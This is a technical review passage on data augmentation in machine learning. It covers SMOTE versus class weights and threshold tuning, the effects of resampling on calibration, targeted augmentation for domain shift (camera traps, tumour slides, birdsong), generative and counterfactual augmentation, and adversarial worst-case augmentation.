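Augmentation could substantially lower these balanced excess risks. The best number of synthetic examples depended on the outcome, classifier and generator. For predicting death with a support vector machine, the best number was often 40–60% of the 39,279 needed to equalise the class counts, or roughly 16,000–24,000. VTSS, tuned by cross-validation, achieved a risk within statistical uncertainty of the lowest in the range tried.

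The results without augmentation are a weak baseline because the models were trained on the natural class ratio but scored as though the classes were equally common. The study compared generators with each other and with the raw data, but not with methods that correct for the class ratio without generating examples.

### Weights and thresholds

Two such methods take very little extra work. One weights the training loss, so that in the boundary example each rare example counts nine times. This removes the imbalance term from Ma and Zhang's decomposition without adding a mismatch term. The other trains on the original data and moves the decision threshold. A model that estimates probabilities correctly gives the rare class a probability of 10% at x = 1, so predicting "rare" above 10% instead of above 50% puts the boundary at 1.

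A generator could still outperform weighting by reducing variance, but one trained only on the n₁ real examples of the rare class doesn't improve on weighting's rate when the class counts are equal. With weighting, the information about the rare class comes from those same examples, and the excess risk typically shrinks as 1/n₁. Ma and Zhang note that the generator's error is at least about 1/√n₁, which makes its squared error at least about 1/n₁.

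The largest independent comparison favours SMOTE, but it included no strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets in 2019. Intharah and colleagues report that SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a random rare example above a random common one, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. The best SMOTE variant added less than 0.01 to SMOTE's average.

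Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, point out that earlier work chose the oversamplers' settings by their results on the test data. When they did the same on 73 datasets, SMOTE and its variants looked considerably better than no oversampling. When they chose the settings on validation data, oversampling still raised the ROC-AUC of weaker classifiers and LightGBM, but not of XGBoost or CatBoost, two strong methods that combine many decision trees. CatBoost without oversampling had the highest average.

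They also measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of rare cases found. At the usual threshold of 50%, oversampling improved F1 for every classifier, but SMOTE was no better than duplicating examples at random. With a tuned threshold, oversampling helped only a small neural network and the support vector machine, which had no threshold to tune because it gave no probabilities.

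Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison on 42 tasks. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the combinations of dataset and classifier by the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies, but in only 49.7% by ROC-AUC. Any method that moves the boundary towards balance raises the geometric mean. In the boundary example, it rises from 0.67 to 0.84 without any improvement in how the model ranks examples. With random forests and gradient boosting, class weights did as well as SMOTE on all four measures reported, and a tuned threshold beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by about 0.04.

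SMOTE did worst with TabPFN-3.5, a newer kind of model. This neural network is pretrained on artificial tables and labels the rows of a new table without further training. Across 38 of the tasks, SMOTE lowered TabPFN-3.5's ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017. Without resampling, TabPFN-3.5 ranked examples better than the random forest and gradient boosting did, whether or not those two used SMOTE.

Papers that propose new variants report more favourable results, but they rarely test simple alternatives. In the survey by Intharah and colleagues, 68 of 69 such papers reported that their own method was the best overall, and only one of 71 studies included plain class weights.

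Published applications can also overstate the benefit. If someone applies SMOTE before setting test data aside, a synthetic training example may lie between a training patient and a test patient, so the test data are no longer independent of the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of applications make this mistake. They cite an earlier review of more than 20 studies predicting preterm birth. The studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first.

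### What happens to predicted probabilities

Many users need a probability as well as a label, for example to tell a patient her risk. Training on equal numbers of each class multiplies the predicted odds of the rare class by the original ratio of common to rare examples. In the boundary example, the model predicts 50% for an input whose true probability is 10%, and 90% for one whose true probability is 50%.

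*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested SMOTE, random duplication of rare examples and random removal of common ones on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Each method equalised the class counts before the risk models were retrained. None systematically improved ROC-AUC, and SMOTE lowered it by a median of about 0.01. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, got worse by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

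In one dataset, 7.4% of hospital admissions for sepsis and related conditions ended in death. A gradient-boosting model had a ROC-AUC of 0.70 with or without SMOTE, but SMOTE worsened its Brier score from 0.067 to 0.225. Predicting a 7.4% risk for everyone would give a score of about 0.069.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, partly defends SMOTE. On five public datasets with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE improved the ranking of examples and did little harm to the predicted probabilities. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, calculated in ten bins. Platt scaling corrects the predicted probabilities by fitting a curve on held-out data.

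| Treatment | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random removal of common examples | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Liu concludes that SMOTE's gains usually outweigh the harm it does, and that anyone who needs probabilities should recalibrate afterwards. The table supports this only in part. After recalibration, which uses 30% of the training data, the SMOTE model's ROC-AUC and F1 were both slightly lower than the untreated model's. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the untreated model would have been just as accurate after recalibration. Four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 common examples per rare one. In simulations summarised by Andersen and colleagues, Carriero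 and colleagues found that recalibration could not always undo the harm.

A simpler correction is to divide the predicted odds by the factor that resampling introduced. This works for random removal, but Liu found that it doesn't work for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes the distribution within the rare class. The faulty generator in the boundary example has the same problem in an extreme form. Dividing the odds by nine gives a prediction of 15% at x = 1, where the true probability is 10%, and 35% at x = 2, where it is 45%.

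The case for SMOTE is therefore strongest when a user needs labels rather than probabilities and must use a weaker classifier, especially one without an adjustable threshold. It may also be stronger when there are more than two classes. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of more than 40 methods on 57 datasets, in which resampling was more competitive on such tasks than on two-class tasks.

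## Augmentation that simulates a known shift

Oversampling prepares a classifier for a target distribution with different class proportions. Often the inputs also look different. For example, a hospital may use a tumour detector trained on slides from other hospitals, where the stains have a different colour. Developers who expect this can vary the stain colour of the training slides.

### Domains and four kinds of feature

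A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as one hospital or one camera. In domain generalisation, a model is trained on some domains and tested on others. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, define the target distribution by picking a domain at random from all possible ones and then drawing an example from it. The training domains are sampled at random from the same collection, so the shift arises only because there are few of them.

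They classify each feature of an input by whether it predicts the label across all domains and whether it varies between domains. The table shows this classification for camera traps, which photograph passing wild animals from a fixed position.

| | Same distribution in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label across all domains | Object features, such as the animal's shape | Robust domain features, such as savanna or forest |
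| Does not predict it | Noise, such as the direction the animal faces | Spurious features, such as two trees or three in the background |

Habitat helps identify an animal because it narrows down the possible species (wild elephants don't live in Guatemala, for example) and because many of the photographed animals are blurred, distant or half hidden. But a spurious feature can look just as useful in the training data. Suppose the only camera with three trees in view stands beside a water hole where zebras drink. A classifier trained on its photographs may learn to associate three trees with zebras, and that association won't hold at the next camera.

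Gao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of augmentation by what they randomise. Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, randomises only noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features and keeps the robust ones.

### Augmentation in place of an intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) describes the problem in causal terms. In one example, most cows in a photograph collection stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A hidden common cause, such as the country where the photograph was taken, influences both the animal (the label) and the landscape (the domain). The domain causes some image features, h_d, such as the background colours, and the label causes others, h_y, such as the animal's shape. The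 image is a function of both, x = f(h_d, h_y).

One way to break the link between animal and landscape is an intervention, such as moving cows to a desert and photographing them there. An augmentation can stand in for this if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means replacing the domain's features with random values. Altering the finished image must therefore give the same result as altering the landscape before anyone took the photograph, and must leave alone every feature that the label causes.

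Rotated digits satisfy this condition. Ilse and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, treated each angle as a domain, trained on three of them and tested on the fourth. Rotating a digit at random has the same effect as sampling a different angle originally, so the angle no longer predicts the label. Random rotation raised average accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%.

An augmentation can preserve the label and still lower accuracy. PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including giraffes and people. Rotating a picture of a giraffe doesn't change its label, but random rotation sharply lowered accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that a model trained without rotation uses the fact that animals and people are usually upright.

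In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) study a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. They prove that augmentation never increases the model's error after an intervention, compared with plain training, if it never changes the correct output. Such augmentation lowers the error if it perturbs the spurious features, and otherwise leaves the error unchanged.

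This is consistent with the courier and sign-flip cases, in which correctly labelled examples raised the error. In those cases the model had too little training data or too limited a set of hypotheses. Akbar and colleagues assume that neither problem occurs, and they measure the error only after an intervention has broken the spurious link.

### Choosing an augmentation with a domain classifier

Ilse and colleagues propose a way to choose from a list of ten augmentations, including changes of brightness, hue and rotation:

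1. Split the examples from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation, train a classifier to recognise the domain from augmented images, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Keep the augmentation that gives the lowest accuracy, along with any others whose results are statistically indistinguishable from it.

If a classifier can't tell which domain an augmented image came from, the augmentation has presumably removed the domain's features. The procedure chose rotation for the rotated digits and four colour changes for PACS. In the third dataset in the table, a digit's colour matched its label 80–90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong by design, so a classifier that uses only shape can't exceed 75% accuracy.

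| Dataset | No augmentation | All augmentations | Selected augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 58.8% | 74.9% |

Using every augmentation at once was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. The selected augmentations also beat the specialised domain-generalisation methods in the comparison, although the best of those methods reached 73.4% on PACS.

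The domain classifier's accuracy shows how much domain information an augmentation removes, but not how much label information it preserves. Painting every image black would therefore score best. The procedure would also favour an augmentation that removes habitat from camera-trap photographs. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually can't check whether an augmentation alters all of the domain features and none of the label features. In their simulation with five domain features and five label features, augmentation that altered some of the label features still beat training without augmentation, provided it also altered at least three domain features.

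Ilse and colleagues treat landscape as spurious when classifying cows and camels, while Gao and colleagues treat habitat as robust when classifying wildlife, because their target distributions differ. Somebody may well photograph a cow on sand, but a camera trap in Kenya won't photograph a jaguar. No procedure that looks only at the training images can determine whether the background is spurious or robust.

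### Why more photographs from the same cameras don't help

Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each domain has its own robust attributes, μ_robust, and spurious attributes, μ_spu. All of them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ². Within a domain, the features that the model sees vary around these attributes with variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much domains differ from each other compared with the variation inside one domain. The label is

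y = β_obj·x_obj + β_robust·μ_robust + noise,

so the spurious attributes have no influence on it.

To see what goes wrong, suppose there is one robust feature, dryness, and one spurious feature, the number of trees, each measured as a difference from its average. Let σ² = 1, τ² = 10 and y = μ_robust, leaving out the other terms. The training data are an unlimited number of photographs from two cameras, whose attributes are (3, 3) and (−3, −3).

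At these two cameras, the tree count predicts y as well as dryness does. Each feature is a noisy measurement, so using both cancels some of the noise, and least squares gives them equal weight. At new cameras, the two attributes are independent.

| Augmentation | Weight on dryness | Weight on trees | Squared error, training cameras | Squared error, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 5.46 |
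| Randomise both features | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Randomise trees only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The errors at the training cameras are for unaltered photographs. The lowest possible error at new cameras is also about 0.91. Plain training has the lowest error on photographs from the training cameras, so choosing a model by its error on a held-out set from those cameras would pick the wrong one. More photographs from these cameras wouldn't help, because dryness and tree count go together at both, but photographs from a third camera in a dry place with few trees would help.

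The same happens whenever the number of training domains, D, is smaller than the number of domain-dependent features, p_dom. The training domains then have no component in at least p_dom − D directions, so least squares gives those directions no weight. The model therefore misses the part of the robust signal that lies in them, which is on average a fraction 1 − D/p_dom of the squared length of β_robust.

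### Four bounds and a case with 300 domains

This argument gives the first of Gao and colleagues' theorems. They all concern the average excess risk over random draws of the training domains, with unlimited data from each. It is convenient to measure this risk in units of

K = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²),

which is the increase in risk from ignoring all domain-dependent features.

| Augmentation | Excess risk in units of K |
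|---|---|
| None | At least 1 − D/p_dom, if D < p_dom |
| Generic | The same bound as with none |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly 1, for any D |
| Targeted | At most 1/D + 2(p_robust + 2)·ln(4D·p_robust)/(D(1 + γ²r)²) |

Here p_robust is the number of robust domain features, and r is any number between 0 and 1 for which D exceeds 2(p_robust + 2)·ln(4D·p_robust)/(1 − r)². The last bound also assumes that γ² is above 1. Generic augmentation has no effect because, with unlimited data, the model already gives the noise features no weight.

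With 300 training domains, 5 robust features, 500 spurious features and γ² = 10, the excess risk without augmentation is at least 1 − 300/505, or 0.41. If the augmentation randomises all domain features, the excess risk is exactly 1. For targeted augmentation, setting r = 0.3 in the bound, which requires at least 249 domains, gives an excess risk of at most 0.003 + 0.025, or about 0.03. Even the best model has an error of 0.1 on the same scale because its features are noisy, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.03 is large.

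As the number of domains D grows, the bound for plain training falls linearly and reaches zero only at 505 domains. The bound for targeted augmentation depends on the 5 robust features instead of all 505, and shrinks roughly as ln(D)/D.

Another theorem gives conditions under which targeted augmentation is guaranteed to beat plain training. With these numbers, the guarantee covers only 240 to 311 domains, but the range is this narrow because the proof is loose. In simulations with the same 5 and 500 features and 100,000 examples, targeted augmentation still beat plain training by a substantial margin with numbers of domains well outside that range.

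Randomising everything never helps in this model when data are unlimited. By the formula in Gao and colleagues' proofs, plain training can't have an excess risk above 1 if γ² is greater than 1. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, however, generic augmentation did lower the error, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. Domain-invariant augmentation beat both generic augmentation and plain training when there were few domains.

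The theorem for targeted augmentation assumes that the augmentation randomises every spurious feature and no robust one. Real augmentations only approximate this, so Gao and colleagues also tested targeted augmentation on real data.

### Wildlife, tumours and birdsong

In the wildlife task, iWildCam, a model trained on photographs from 243 camera traps must name the species in photographs from new ones. The targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a photograph with no animals in it, taken by a camera that has also recorded that species. This changes the details of the background but roughly preserves the habitat.

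The training slides in the Camelyon17 tumour dataset come from three hospitals. Pathologists colour the tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. An augmentation called stain colour jitter converts each pixel's colour into amounts of dye, randomly scales and shifts those amounts, and converts them back into a colour. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

The birdsong dataset has 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon Basin and the north-eastern United States. Nine of the microphones supply the training data. The augmentation pastes a bird's call into a recording from the same region, whose background may include local insects. It then varies the colours of the spectrogram to imitate different microphone settings.

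The table gives results on new domains. For wildlife and birdsong, the measure is F1 averaged over species.

| Task | No augmentation | Best competing method | Pasting onto any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (F1) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Birdsong (F1) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Tumours (accuracy) | – | 75.3% | – | 90.5% |

The competing methods included RandAugment, mixup and several algorithms that train a network to ignore the domain. Mixup sometimes lowered performance, perhaps because it blends the features that matter, such as the shapes of cells.

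The fourth column tests the theory's central claim, that an augmentation should preserve the robust features. Pasting animals onto any empty background, including those from places where the species doesn't occur, lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.7. For birds, ignoring the region lowered the score by 4.1 points. Pasting animals only within the same country gave 36.7, which supports the view that the targeted version preserves the habitat.

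But indiscriminate pasting still scored 4.5 points higher than no augmentation on wildlife and 5.9 points higher on birdsong. So most of the gain came from varying the background at all, and a smaller part came from choosing it well. The simulation with 5,000 examples predicts this, but the theorems for unlimited data don't.

The birdsong test has only three new microphones, so Gao and colleagues checked that those recordings weren't simply harder. A model trained on other clips from the same three microphones scored 51.9 on them, compared with 23.9 for a model trained on the original nine, so the shift explains the low scores. Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, has a single test hospital, so the 15-point gain is evidence about one change of stain, not about hospitals in general.

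These were small networks by present standards. Gao and colleagues also adapted CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model pretrained on images and captions. Targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on tumours from 96.0% to 97.1% and its wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without targeted augmentation, the large model did better on both tasks than the small networks did with it. Pretraining on varied images seems to provide much of the benefit of targeted augmentation, but not all of it.

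### Learning to simulate the shift

A generator can learn from examples to turn one hospital's slides into another's, which no simple formula can do. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 slides with tumours and 100 without, and hospital B supplies 100 with and 900 without. A classifier that recognises only the hospital's colours is right on 90% of these slides. If a generator translates every slide into the other hospital's style, and the translated copies are added to the originals with their labels unchanged, each style has 1,000 slides with tumours and 1,000 without. Colour then no longer predicts the label.

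In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning behind this. They assume that an image's attributes, such as diagnosis and hospital, may occur in different combinations in training and in use, but that images with given attributes have the same distribution in both. A generator that has learned this distribution can then supply any combination of attributes that the training set lacks. If the generator were perfect, the added examples would have exactly the right distribution.

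They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Their learned augmentation used CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. The best method depended on the shift:

- When an attribute went with the label in training but not in the test, CycleGAN was consistently best.
- When some attribute values were rare in training, pretraining on ImageNet was consistently best. CycleGAN helped less.
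- When some values were absent from training, pretraining and the usual crops, flips and colour changes did best on average.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped mainly on artificial datasets and often did not help on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. When the training set was small, hand-made augmentations did poorly, but CycleGAN and pretraining still helped.

Hand-made augmentations worked best when they imitated real variation in an attribute. Colour jitter was essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17. Colour jitter shifts colours in any direction, whereas the stain jitter that worked for Gao and colleagues shifts them only in the ways that dyes do. Wiles and colleagues recommend hand-made augmentations when they match part of the true variation, and learned augmentations otherwise. They found no way to tell from a dataset alone which method would work best.

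In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) replaced CycleGAN with diffusion models. They trained each model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. Each model took the diagnosis as an input, and sometimes also the hospital or a patient attribute such as sex. They then generated images that represented every group equally but kept each disease as common as before, and mixed these with the real training images.

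On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital rose by 7.7 points. The generated slides also had colour augmentation applied, so the gain combines the effects of generation and colour augmentation. For chest X-rays, the training and test images came from different public collections, and the generator had seen nothing from the test collection. The average ROC-AUC over five conditions improved by 5.2%, and the difference between the sexes shrank by 44.6%.

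Their most striking result is on photographs of skin conditions. For a model trained on labelled images from the United States and tested on images from Australia, sensitivity to four high-risk conditions (the share of cases the model catches) improved by 63.5%. But the baseline was weak because the researchers had cut the training data to at most 100 images from one sex. The generator had also learned from unlabelled Australian images that the baseline never received, so part of the gain may come from access to more images, as with the text-to-image generators that Geng and colleagues studied.

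Dermatologists judged half of the synthetic skin images good enough for a diagnosis. Among those images, the dermatologists' first diagnosis matched the condition the image was meant to show 56% of the time, compared with 54% for real photographs in a separate exercise.

### Counterfactual scans and prompts

More recent work on medical images often tries to generate counterfactuals. A counterfactual X-ray shows how the same patient's chest would have looked on another scanner, with everything else unchanged, whereas an ordinary conditional generator produces an image of a new patient each time. *Pixel-level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder to make three versions of each X-ray. One changes only the scanner, one changes only whether there is fluid around the lungs, and one changes both. It then applies ordinary augmentations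 such as rotation and blur, which can't imitate these changes by themselves.

According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), training a network to treat such scanner counterfactuals alike made it more robust on chest X-rays and mammograms, especially when data from a scanner were scarce. However, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) points out that many medical papers use "counterfactual" for any synthetic edit that keeps the patient recognisable. Such an edit may also change features other than the intended one, in which case it doesn't meet Ilse and colleagues' condition.

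*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) notes that most of these generators learn from scratch on the domain they are meant to imitate, and it starts from large pretrained image models instead. A text-to-image model can sometimes simulate a shift from a prompt alone. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested this with 20 photographs for each of 345 classes and prompts that named the class and the target style. Accuracy improved considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches, but little on quick line drawings, probably because the diffusion model couldn't produce anything like them.

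A generator that hasn't learned how a class looks in the target domain needs more than the class name. *SGN* (2026) gives a fixed generator a few representative examples from that domain during generation, so the generator doesn't need retraining for each new domain.

### When nobody knows the shift

All these methods require someone who knows which features will change and can change them without altering anything else. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to targeted augmentation. Pasting animals requires an outline of each one, stain jitter requires knowledge of dyes, and neither method transfers to another problem. A developer who overlooks a spurious feature gets no protection against it.

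Researchers can test an augmentation before relying on it. Wang and colleagues use a measure called connectivity, from earlier work by Shen and colleagues. It is the test error of a classifier trained to tell two groups of augmented images apart. A good augmentation makes images of the same species from two cameras hard to tell apart, while keeping different species easy to distinguish. The table gives average errors for pairs of groups from iWildCam.

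| Augmentation | Same species, different cameras | Different species, different cameras | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.33 |
| RandAugment | 22.4% | 13.0% | 1.72 |
| Pasting within the species' range | 25.4% | 6.3% | 4.03 |

RandAugment makes the camera almost as hard to identify as pasting does, but it also makes the species harder to tell apart. Painting every image black would give a ratio of about 1, so this test would not favour it, whereas selecting by domain accuracy alone could.

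Another reply is to let unlabelled images from the target domain supply the missing knowledge. The method in *D-GAP* (2025), by the same group, mixes each training image with one from the target domain. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the outlines, so D-GAP keeps them and changes the amplitudes, which carry more of the style:

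new amplitude = (1 − D)·(source amplitude) + D·(target amplitude).

The weight D is larger for frequencies to which the model's loss is more sensitive. For instance, mixing amplitudes of 10 and 2 gives 8 if the weight on the second is 0.25, and 4 if it is 0.75. D-GAP then blends in some of the target image's pixels to restore lost detail.

| Task | No augmentation | Pixel blending only | D-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
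| Wildlife (F1) | 31.2 | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| Tumours (accuracy) | 91.4% | 69.8% | 96.4% |
| Birdsong (F1) | 30.1 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
| Galaxy shapes (accuracy) | 54.3% | 68.2% | 83.4% |

These results show that an augmentation can work without being designed by an expert, but they don't show that expert design is worthless. On wildlife, the score is 0.3 points above the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues got by pasting animals, which is less than the standard error of their result. On tumours, the newer training procedure beat stain jitter's original 90.5% even without augmentation, so the comparison with the 2023 result is weak evidence about the augmentations themselves. When Wang and colleagues compared methods with matching pretraining, they described D-GAP's results as better than or comparable to those of the hand-made augmentations.

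D-GAP also assumes that the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive reflect the domain more than the class. The evidence for this is modest. On the galaxy images, the most sensitive tenth of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 between images of different classes from the same telescope, and by 0.545 between images of the same class from different telescopes. D-GAP also can't help until the first images from the target domain arrive, which may be too late for a product meant to work in any hospital.

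Developers who have no such images may still know which properties are irrelevant, even if they don't know what values to expect. Engineers who train robots in simulation can't predict the lighting in every building, so they vary lighting, textures and physical parameters over a wide range. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) applies this to language-model agents by adding irrelevant text to the situations they train on, and finds that it helps prevent a loss of performance in new domains.

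Ordinary random augmentation takes fewer resources and is an option if training can make better use of it. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, found that learning from one random augmentation can distort the features learned from another. Reducing this distortion improved results on several benchmarks in which all the training data came from one domain. Developers can also search for the changes that most increase the model's loss, but these changes may not resemble the shift that occurs in use.

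## Keeping generated examples informative

An added example is informative if training on it lowers the model's risk on the target distribution. An exact copy of a training photograph is harmless but uninformative. A heavily altered copy may correct a mistake that a classifier would otherwise make in use, or it may no longer match its label. Developers who don't know which features will change need other ways to find informative examples, such as searching for inputs that the model gets wrong or selecting from a generator's output.

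### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured both how far an augmentation departs from the real data and how much variety it adds. Both measures depend on the model:

- Affinity compares two accuracies of a model trained on clean images. It is the accuracy on augmented validation images minus the accuracy on clean ones. If the model scores 90% on clean images and 75% on rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −15 points.
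- Diversity is the average training loss at the end of training with the augmentation. It is high when the augmentation keeps producing images that the model hasn't managed to fit.

At equal diversity, augmentations with higher affinity gave better test accuracy, and at equal affinity, more diverse ones generally did too. Augmentations with low affinity could still help. Rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees raised test accuracy by more than 2 points, despite an affinity below −15 points. As the share of images rotated by 60 degrees increased from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, while accuracy rose and then fell.

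The two measures are better for describing past results than for choosing an augmentation. No formula predicts accuracy from them, and measuring diversity requires training the model to the end, when its accuracy can be measured directly.

Diversity can also be high because the augmentation has made the images useless. If an augmentation paints every CIFAR-10 image black, the model can only guess among ten classes, and its training loss stays at ln 10, or about 2.3. The problem shows up in the affinity, which is about −80 points. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that searching only for the highest training loss would erase all the information in the images.

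Even a very unsuitable augmentation can be informative early in training. In one study, flipping every image upside down throughout training cut test accuracy by almost half. But flipping images only during the first third of training, then switching to clean ones, gave higher final accuracy than no augmentation.

### Searching for the worst case

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, search for examples with a high loss but limit how far the search can go. They assume that the training data come from a single domain and that nothing from the target domain is available. With P as the training distribution, they look for the model f that minimises

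max R_P′(f), over all distributions P′ with D(P′, P) ≤ ρ.

The model should therefore do as well as possible under the worst shift within a radius ρ.

D is a Wasserstein distance computed on features instead of pixels. Let z(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for input x, and let c(x, x′) be ½‖z(x′) − z(x)‖² if x and x′ have the same label and infinite otherwise. D(P′, P) is the lowest average of c over all couplings of the two distributions. Colouring a grey photograph changes most of its pixels but should hardly change its features, so D can stay small even when the appearance changes a lot.

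Finding the worst distribution exactly is intractable, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty of strength γ. For each example they look for the input x′ that achieves

φ(x, y) = max [ℓ(f(x′), y) − (γ/2)·‖z(x′) − z(x)‖²].

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network briefly on the current dataset (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Draw examples from the dataset and alter each input by gradient ascent, so that the loss minus the penalty rises. The digit experiments used 15 steps.
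3. Add the altered inputs to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few times, then train on the whole enlarged dataset.

Suppose the loss on an example rises by 2 for each unit that its features move in the worst direction. Moving the example t units in that direction raises the loss by 2t and incurs a penalty of γt²/2, so the increase in loss minus the penalty is largest at t = 2/γ. With γ = 4, the search moves the example by half a unit. The loss rises by 1 and the penalty is 0.5, so φ is 0.5 higher than the original loss. With a smaller γ, the search moves the example further.

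### What the search guarantees

Because φ is a maximum, no shift can produce a higher loss without paying for it in distance. For every distribution P′,

R_P′(f) ≤ E_P[φ] + γ·D(P′, P),

and for any shift within the radius the last term is at most γρ. If the average loss in the example is 0.3, the average of φ is 0.8. A shift that moves every example by half a unit has D = 0.125, so its risk is at most 0.8 + 4 × 0.125 = 1.3. The worst shift of that size reaches exactly this value.

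This guarantee doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features, as targeted augmentation does. It does require the search to find the global maximum, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower local one. E_P[φ] is also an average over the whole distribution, which a finite training set can only estimate. Examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, so every P′ within the radius has the same class proportions as P, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a hospital where tumours are twice as common as in P.

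Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits. For every γ they tried, their method beat plain training on house numbers, digits with coloured backgrounds and computer-generated digits. But accuracy fell on USPS, another set of scanned handwritten digits that closely resembles MNIST. They explain that the search prepares the network for distant domains but doesn't explore nearby ones. Adversarial training similarly lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

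### An unknown radius and an unprotected label

Nobody knows ρ beforehand, and it can't be estimated from validation data from the training domain. Volpi and colleagues therefore trained seven models with values of γ between one millionth and 1 and, for each test image, used the model with the most confident prediction. This raised accuracy on the distant domains, but it is a heuristic, since a confident prediction can be wrong. The radius also grows during the procedure because each round measures distance from the example it starts with, which may itself be an altered copy. Three rounds of half a unit can therefore move an input by 1.5 units.

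The distance limit may also be too large to protect the label. Suppose horizontal position is the only feature on the sheet of paper with dots to the left of the 5 cm mark and crosses to the right. For a classifier with its boundary at 5 cm, the loss on a dot increases as the dot moves right. From a dot at 4.2 cm, a search with a limit of 0.5 cm ends at 4.7 cm, where the label is still correct. With a limit of 2 cm, it ends at 6.2 cm and adds an example labelled "dot" that should be labelled "cross".

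The infinite cost doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the recorded label from changing, not the true class of the altered input. An accurate classifier doesn't prevent it either. If a classifier is right about every possible input, its prediction can differ from an altered example's label only when that label is wrong. The search is most useful when the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the background, because changing the background then raises the loss without changing the true class.

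### Separate limits for different parts of the problem

Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, object that the feature limit keeps new examples too close to the training data. They require an altered example to stay within ρ of the original in feature space but at least η away in input space. To push images away, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on the training domain. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the search raises the reconstruction error along with the classification loss. The images change more in appearance, but the limit on feature distance is still the only safeguard for their labels.

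If several training domains are available, the differences between them can suggest a radius. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, compute an average distribution for each class and use its distance to the furthest training domain as that class's radius. In a collection of photographs from four sources, these radii were too large, because for all ten pairs among the five classes, the two radii added up to more than the distance between the average distributions. If two average distributions are 3 units apart and both radii are 2, the worst distributions for the two classes can coincide, and no classifier can separate them.

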